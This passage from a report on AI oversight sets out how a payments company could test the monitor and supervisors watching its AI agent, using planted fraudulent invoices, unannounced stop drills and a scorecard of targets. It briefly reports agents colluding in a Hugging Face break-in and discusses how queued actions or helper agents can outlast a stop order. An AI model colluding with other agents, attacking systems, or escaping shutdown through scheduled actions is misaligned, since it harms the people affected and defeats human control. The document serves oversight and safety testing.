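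Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards missing rare targets was larger when people learned the right answer after every case, probably because the feedback kept confirming how rare targets were. The company should therefore tell supervisors how they did on planted payments but not congratulate them on every harmless payment they release.

Internal auditors could invent suppliers whose bank accounts the company controls, so that it loses no money if a forged invoice is paid. They would submit these invoices before the monitor's check to test the monitor and the supervisor together, and would vary the shift and the type of fraud. If the company stopped 69 of 100 planted payments in a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the share stopped would run from 59% to 77%. Preparing the 100 invoices would take 50 hours, at half an hour each.

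A hundred planted cases are too few to judge individual supervisors. If five supervisors share them, each gets about 20, and one who catches 16 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planted cases also don't replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

### Unannounced stop drills

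A stop drill measures the time from an order to stop until the last affected system confirms that it has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a 2026 proposal, calls this a "stand-down drill". Before giving agents any access, an organisation would have to show that they lose access to every system and stop all activity when told to stand down.

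The proposal requires the agents to be working as a team during the drill because of the Hugging Face break-in. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Stopping one agent in a test would not have shown whether the others could carry on its work.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a procedure in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including some that wait in a queue, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Because a green light on a dashboard is not enough, someone then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it delegated have ended, and the logs recorded it all.

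The payments company's drill should include a planted payment scheduled for the next morning. Suppose the agent's main process ends after 2 seconds, its helper agents end after 15, and the payment queue is clear after 40. If the scheduled payment still goes out at 6 a.m., the stop has failed, but an observer who left after a minute would have recorded a success. The observation period therefore has to be longer than the longest delay the agent can set.

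An unannounced drill also tests the person on duty, who at 3 a.m. may lack the right login or be afraid to halt the company's payments without asking a manager. One senior person should know about the drill in advance so they can call it off in a real emergency.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. Even after 12 successful monthly drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The company can run technical drills every night on a copy of the system at little cost, but live drills delay real payments, so they will probably remain rare.

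### Designing the set of targets

Each speed target needs an accompanying measure of decision quality. If supervisors halve their veto times but their correct decisions fall from 80% to 60%, about 100 planted alerts before the change and 100 after would be enough to reveal the drop. However, even with the faster median veto time, the company is worse off once accuracy falls below 76.5%. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 2,200 planted alerts in each period, so the quality measure can catch large drops in accuracy but may miss modest ones.

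A target range should have a floor as well as a ceiling. With a median of 20 seconds and σ = 0.6, about 1% of decisions take less than 5 seconds. If 5% of releases were that fast, a manager should check whether the supervisor had opened the invoices. The manager should also ask why if the false-alarm rate suddenly halves, since someone may have muted alerts. These floors should trigger an investigation, not force people to wait. Becker and colleagues note that making people pause before they answered did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

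People should not measure performance on which they themselves are judged, as the altered ambulance times in England showed. In the payments company, internal auditors should plant the fake payments and keep the records, and neither the supervisors nor the monitor's developers should know which payments are fake. This work might take half of one person's time. Tsipursky recommends an outside evaluator for stop drills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

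The company should also decide in advance what it will do when it misses a target. OpenAI's staff had an alert about port scanning but let the evaluation continue, and people can easily find reasons to continue when stopping is expensive. The main options differ greatly in cost.

| Response | Cost to the payments company | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold flagged payments for 86 seconds instead of 60 | A 26-second delay for about 109 payments a day | Vetoes come too late |
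| Let the agent pay only known suppliers at unchanged bank accounts, with people approving the rest | About 17 staff hours a day if 5% of payments need a two-minute approval | The monitor or the supervisor misses too many forgeries |
| Keep a second supervisor on duty day and night | About five more employees | Alerts queue up or nobody is at the desk |

Narrower permissions can disrupt much more work at an AI company. When OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems, it reviewed each workload before letting it resume, and some needed further changes first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards. Tsipursky's rule is that a failed drill should lead to a repair before an agent gets wider permissions, while successful drills can justify widening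 them carefully.

### A scorecard for the payments company

The targets below are examples for a company that has already lengthened its hold to 86 seconds, which gives a veto window of 81 seconds. For time-to-veto, allowing at most four late vetoes in a sample of 181 gives the same 95% confidence as allowing none in a sample of 59, but a team that is late 1% of the time would nearly always pass the larger test.

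| Indicator | Definition | Target | Sample needed | Paired check | Action on a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-veto | Time from alert to confirmed cancellation; alerts left undecided count as late | At most 5% late on each shift | 181 alerts on bad payments per shift, at most 4 late | Non-response rate; releases made in under 5 seconds | Lengthen the hold |
| Non-response rate | Share of alerts on planted bad payments that no veto stopped in time, for any reason | At most 25% | About 90 alerts a quarter | Wrong vetoes | Add a second reviewer for the type of fraud missed |
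| Wrong vetoes | Share of harmless flagged payments that the supervisor cancelled | At most 10% | Every cancellation for a month | Non-response rate | Retrain supervisors; show more invoice details |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless payments flagged ÷ all harmless payments | 0.5% to 1.5% | One week of payments | Miss rate | If high, fix the commonest causes; if low, look for muted alerts |
| Miss rate | Bad payments not flagged ÷ all bad payments | At most 15% | 100 planted payments a quarter, plus 64 audits a day | False-alarm rate | Lower the alert threshold |
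| Incident response compliance | Incidents with every step on time ÷ incidents whose deadlines have passed | At least 90% | 29 incidents in a row with no late step | Time from bad payment to detection | Add response staff |
| Stop time | Time from stop order until the last system confirms | At most 60 seconds | One unannounced drill a month | Payments made or logins still working after the order | Suspend the agent's right to pay until staff repair the fault |
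| Harm | Money lost to bad payments and wrong vetoes, minus money recovered | Annual limit set by the board | All known cases, updated after 90 days | Number of bad payments that got through | Narrow the agent's permissions |
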